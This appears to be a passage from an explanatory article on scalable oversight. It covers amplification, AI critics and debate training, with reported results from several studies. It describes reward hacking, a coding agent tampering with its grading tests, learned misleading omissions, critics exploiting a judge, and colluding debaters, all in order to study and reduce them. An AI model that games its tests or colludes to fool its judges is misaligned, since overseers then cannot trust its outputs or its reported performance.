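In the 2018 amplification experiments, H and the assistants produced an answer and X learned to copy it. In recursive reward modelling, the new agent proposes the answer and people rate it with AI help. The agent can therefore find a design that nobody on the team would have thought of, but it has an incentive to make a poor design look good. The two methods become very similar when H and the assistants supply a reward instead of answers to copy.

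An AI critic is a simpler way to help a human judge. One model writes an answer, another points out possible flaws, and a person rates the answer. Unlike in debate, the model that wrote the answer doesn't reply. The critic can raise a problem that the person hadn't considered, whereas in amplification H has to think of a useful question to ask.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people who saw a model's criticisms of answers found more flaws of every severity, especially minor ones, in about the same amount of time. They also rated the answers lower. They edited only 15.3 per cent of the criticisms they used, so the quality of their evaluations depended heavily on the model.

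McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used human feedback to train models to critique computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' reviews to human reviews 63 per cent of the time. The models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but they also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

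People can add more on questions where the AI is unsure. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, an AI checker judged 87.7 per cent of sentences correctly. Accuracy rose to 89.3 per cent when people judged the 280 of 1,918 sentences on which the AI was least confident. It rose to 91.3 per cent when they could also see the AI's search results and quotations, but not its verdict. Jain and colleagues didn't train a model on these ratings, so the study doesn't show how much such training would improve one.

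### Training models to argue

The first experiments that trained language models to debate used stories that the judge couldn't read. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, models based on Claude 2 learned to argue for assigned answers, and another model, the judge, learned to pick the right answer. The judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1 to 77.7 per cent. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67 per cent despite similar training. Stronger debaters had no clear effect on the judge's accuracy, so most of the gain seems to have come from training the judge.

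In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained the debaters and kept the judge fixed. The debaters were copies of Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that had learned from human verdicts in earlier experiments. Over two rounds, one debater defended the right answer and the other a plausible wrong one.

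At each turn, the model in training wrote two alternative speeches for the same side. The debate continued from both, and each speech earned a reward r equal to the confidence that the judge ended up having in that side. The researchers turned the two rewards into a target preference for the first speech:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-7(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

If the first speech left the judge 80 per cent confident and the second 60 per cent, the target would be about 80 per cent. Training then made the model more likely to write speeches like the first. This uses more information than recording only which speech was better, because a large difference in confidence affects training more than a small one.

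The trained debater beat its untrained version 82.5 per cent of the time. Judges were also 4 percentage points more accurate when both debaters were trained than when neither was. Training a single consultant to persuade the judge made it more persuasive but didn't make the judge more accurate.

After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as much text from the story. The consultants seemed to quote less, and 98 per cent of what they quoted in their second speech repeated material from their first. The debaters' methods also worked well on a different judge, but much of what the consultants had learned worked only on the judge they had trained with.

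To find out why debate helped, Arnesen and colleagues compared four ways of presenting the arguments:

| What the judge read | Judge was right |
|---|---|
| One consultant's case for an assigned answer | 68% |
| A case for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| A case for each answer, read together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Judges benefited mostly from seeing a case for both answers. Replies seemed to matter little, since judges were as accurate after one round, when neither debater had yet been able to respond, as after two. This is a problem for the theory of debate, which relies on one side exposing the other's mistakes, but models of this size may have been poor at rebuttal.

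The researchers assigned the debaters their answers, so the debaters learned to argue better but not to choose the true answer. The experiment therefore couldn't test whether debate training improves a model's own first answer, as it is meant to.

### Training models to answer

Two teams, one at Google DeepMind and the other led by Wells, tested debate on mathematics problems in 2026. In both experiments, one player, Alice, solves a problem, another, Bob, criticises her solution, and a weaker model judges whether her answer is right. DeepMind's paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, reports that training made Alice's answers more accurate in the experiment by Wells and colleagues. The model in that experiment could already solve most of the problems, though, and DeepMind's researchers think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens per turn.

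DeepMind used harder problems, similar to those in an American competition for strong school students. A model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash played both Alice and Bob. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training and could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. It judged each debate eight times. If six verdicts favoured Alice, she received 0.75 points and Bob 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

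For comparison, they trained a model on the judge's verdicts without Bob. This is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the "RLAIF" of the title. They trained another by rewarding it for matching the right answers.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge, no debate | 72.6% |
| AI judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| Right answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed a little under half of the gap between AI feedback and the right answers:

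$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 0.45$$

As training continued without Bob, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to satisfy the judge instead of solving the problems, which is known as reward hacking. With Bob, accuracy levelled off near its peak, and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. On a task with no known answers, developers wouldn't know when accuracy had peaked, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is much safer. Carro and colleagues describe this as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary AI feedback.

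In both teams' experiments, critics also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. DeepMind's results depended on limiting critiques to 150 words, but a critic may need more space to explain a subtle mistake.

DeepMind also tried simpler remedies. In one, Alice wrote her solution in short numbered steps so that the judge could check them one at a time. Her accuracy peaked lower than under ordinary AI feedback and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics. In preliminary runs, using a critic that didn't train alongside Alice was no better than using no critic.

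In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. Alice did at first, but training overrode the instruction, and peak accuracy was about the same as before. The same thing happened without a debate. The researchers call this a relatively mild test, since it doesn't show what would happen to a model that had learned bad behaviour in training.

The difference of two percentage points is less certain than it looks, because it comes from four debate runs and three runs without debate, and the statistical analysis treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Debate also took longer to train, partly because only half of the training examples improved Alice's solutions. Mathematics may suit debate unusually well, because a judge can often check a specific objection. A judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one when the question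 has no clear answer.

The method also depends on Alice and Bob really competing. In a post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers point out that two already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge. They therefore want to start debate training before models are likely to collude.

### How close is present training to amplification?

Developers also train language models in ways that resemble amplification, though they don't call it that. In these methods, a slow process produces or selects good answers, and the model learns from them.

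| Training method | What plays the part of amplification | What plays the part of distillation | Where human judgement enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on answers reached by longer reasoning | The model works on a problem at length | The model learns to reach such answers more directly | People choose the problems and decide which answers to keep |
| AI feedback guided by written principles | A model uses the principles to compare or grade answers | The model in training learns from the grades | People write the principles and check the grading |
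| Tasks with checkable answers | The model makes many attempts, and a program marks them | Training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely | People choose the tasks and decide what counts as success |

One view is that this is essentially amplification. A model that reasons for longer can do better than the same model answering at once, just as H and several copies of X can do better than X alone. The next version is then trained on the better answers. AlphaGo Zero, which Christiano himself used as a comparison, learned this way with no person involved, and in the original plan H would gradually let X choose the subquestions. Language models have also learned from many written examples of people dividing up problems, so a model's long reasoning might roughly imitate what H would do.

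The opposing view is that the resemblance extends only to the growth in capability, because the argument for safety depends on the person who directs the team. When a model reasons alone, no person chooses its subquestions or weighs the replies. If training rewards only the final answer, it reinforces any reasoning that leads to a rewarded answer, even if a person would disapprove of the steps.

The difference is clearest in checkable tasks. DeepMind's researchers give the example of a coding agent that discovers it can alter the tests used to grade its work. If the altered tests give it a higher score, training will reinforce the tampering. They worry that a model rewarded often enough for this could come to behave as if the ends justify the means. Christiano wanted to build capability without this kind of search for whatever scores highest. A person who could see the agent's steps might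 object to tampering that a program checking only the score can't detect.

Written principles bring in human values more directly, but a model interprets them in each case. Suppose one principle is that answers should be honest, and the grading model consistently misses one kind of misleading omission. The model in training will learn to make such omissions, even though the people who wrote the principle would object to them. In amplification, H might notice the problem while combining the assistants' replies, but with AI feedback somebody has to find it by checking the grades.

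The second view is stronger on safety. Present methods give evidence that a model can learn from its own slower work, which amplification needs. They give little evidence that a model keeps good aims through the process, because they leave out the person who was supposed to supply those aims. The book summariser was closer to the original idea in this respect than most later work, because people judged the model's work on the pieces, even though a program split the books.

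Debate training is also moving away from human judges. DeepMind's researchers argue that people can't quickly judge an agent's attempt at a task when the record runs to millions of tokens. They would have a model give the verdicts, while people design the rules of the debate, audit the results and improve the method. Irving and Askell asked whether people judge debates well. Under this proposal, the question would become whether people can tell from an audit that an AI judge is making mistakes.

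### Use in released models

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI ran their critics on ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless" and found hundreds of errors, even though most of the tasks didn't involve code. This shows that critics can improve checks on real training data, but it doesn't test a model trained with their help.

DeepMind's researchers expect developers to use current AI systems to provide rewards for training the next generation, and they see debate as a way to make those rewards more accurate. Their own results come from research runs on mathematics, and they have not yet extended the method to tasks without clear answers.

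In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described scalable oversight as mostly discussed in theory. The post reports on a related problem, in which a strong model has to learn from a weaker one without picking up its limitations. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better training methods, using two small open models. The best method closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could achieve, compared with 23 per cent for methods that two human researchers had tuned for a week.

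Anthropic then tried that method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the system it uses to train its released models, and found no statistically significant improvement. It tested only one idea and used a simple way of scoring the results, so a better method might still work at that scale.
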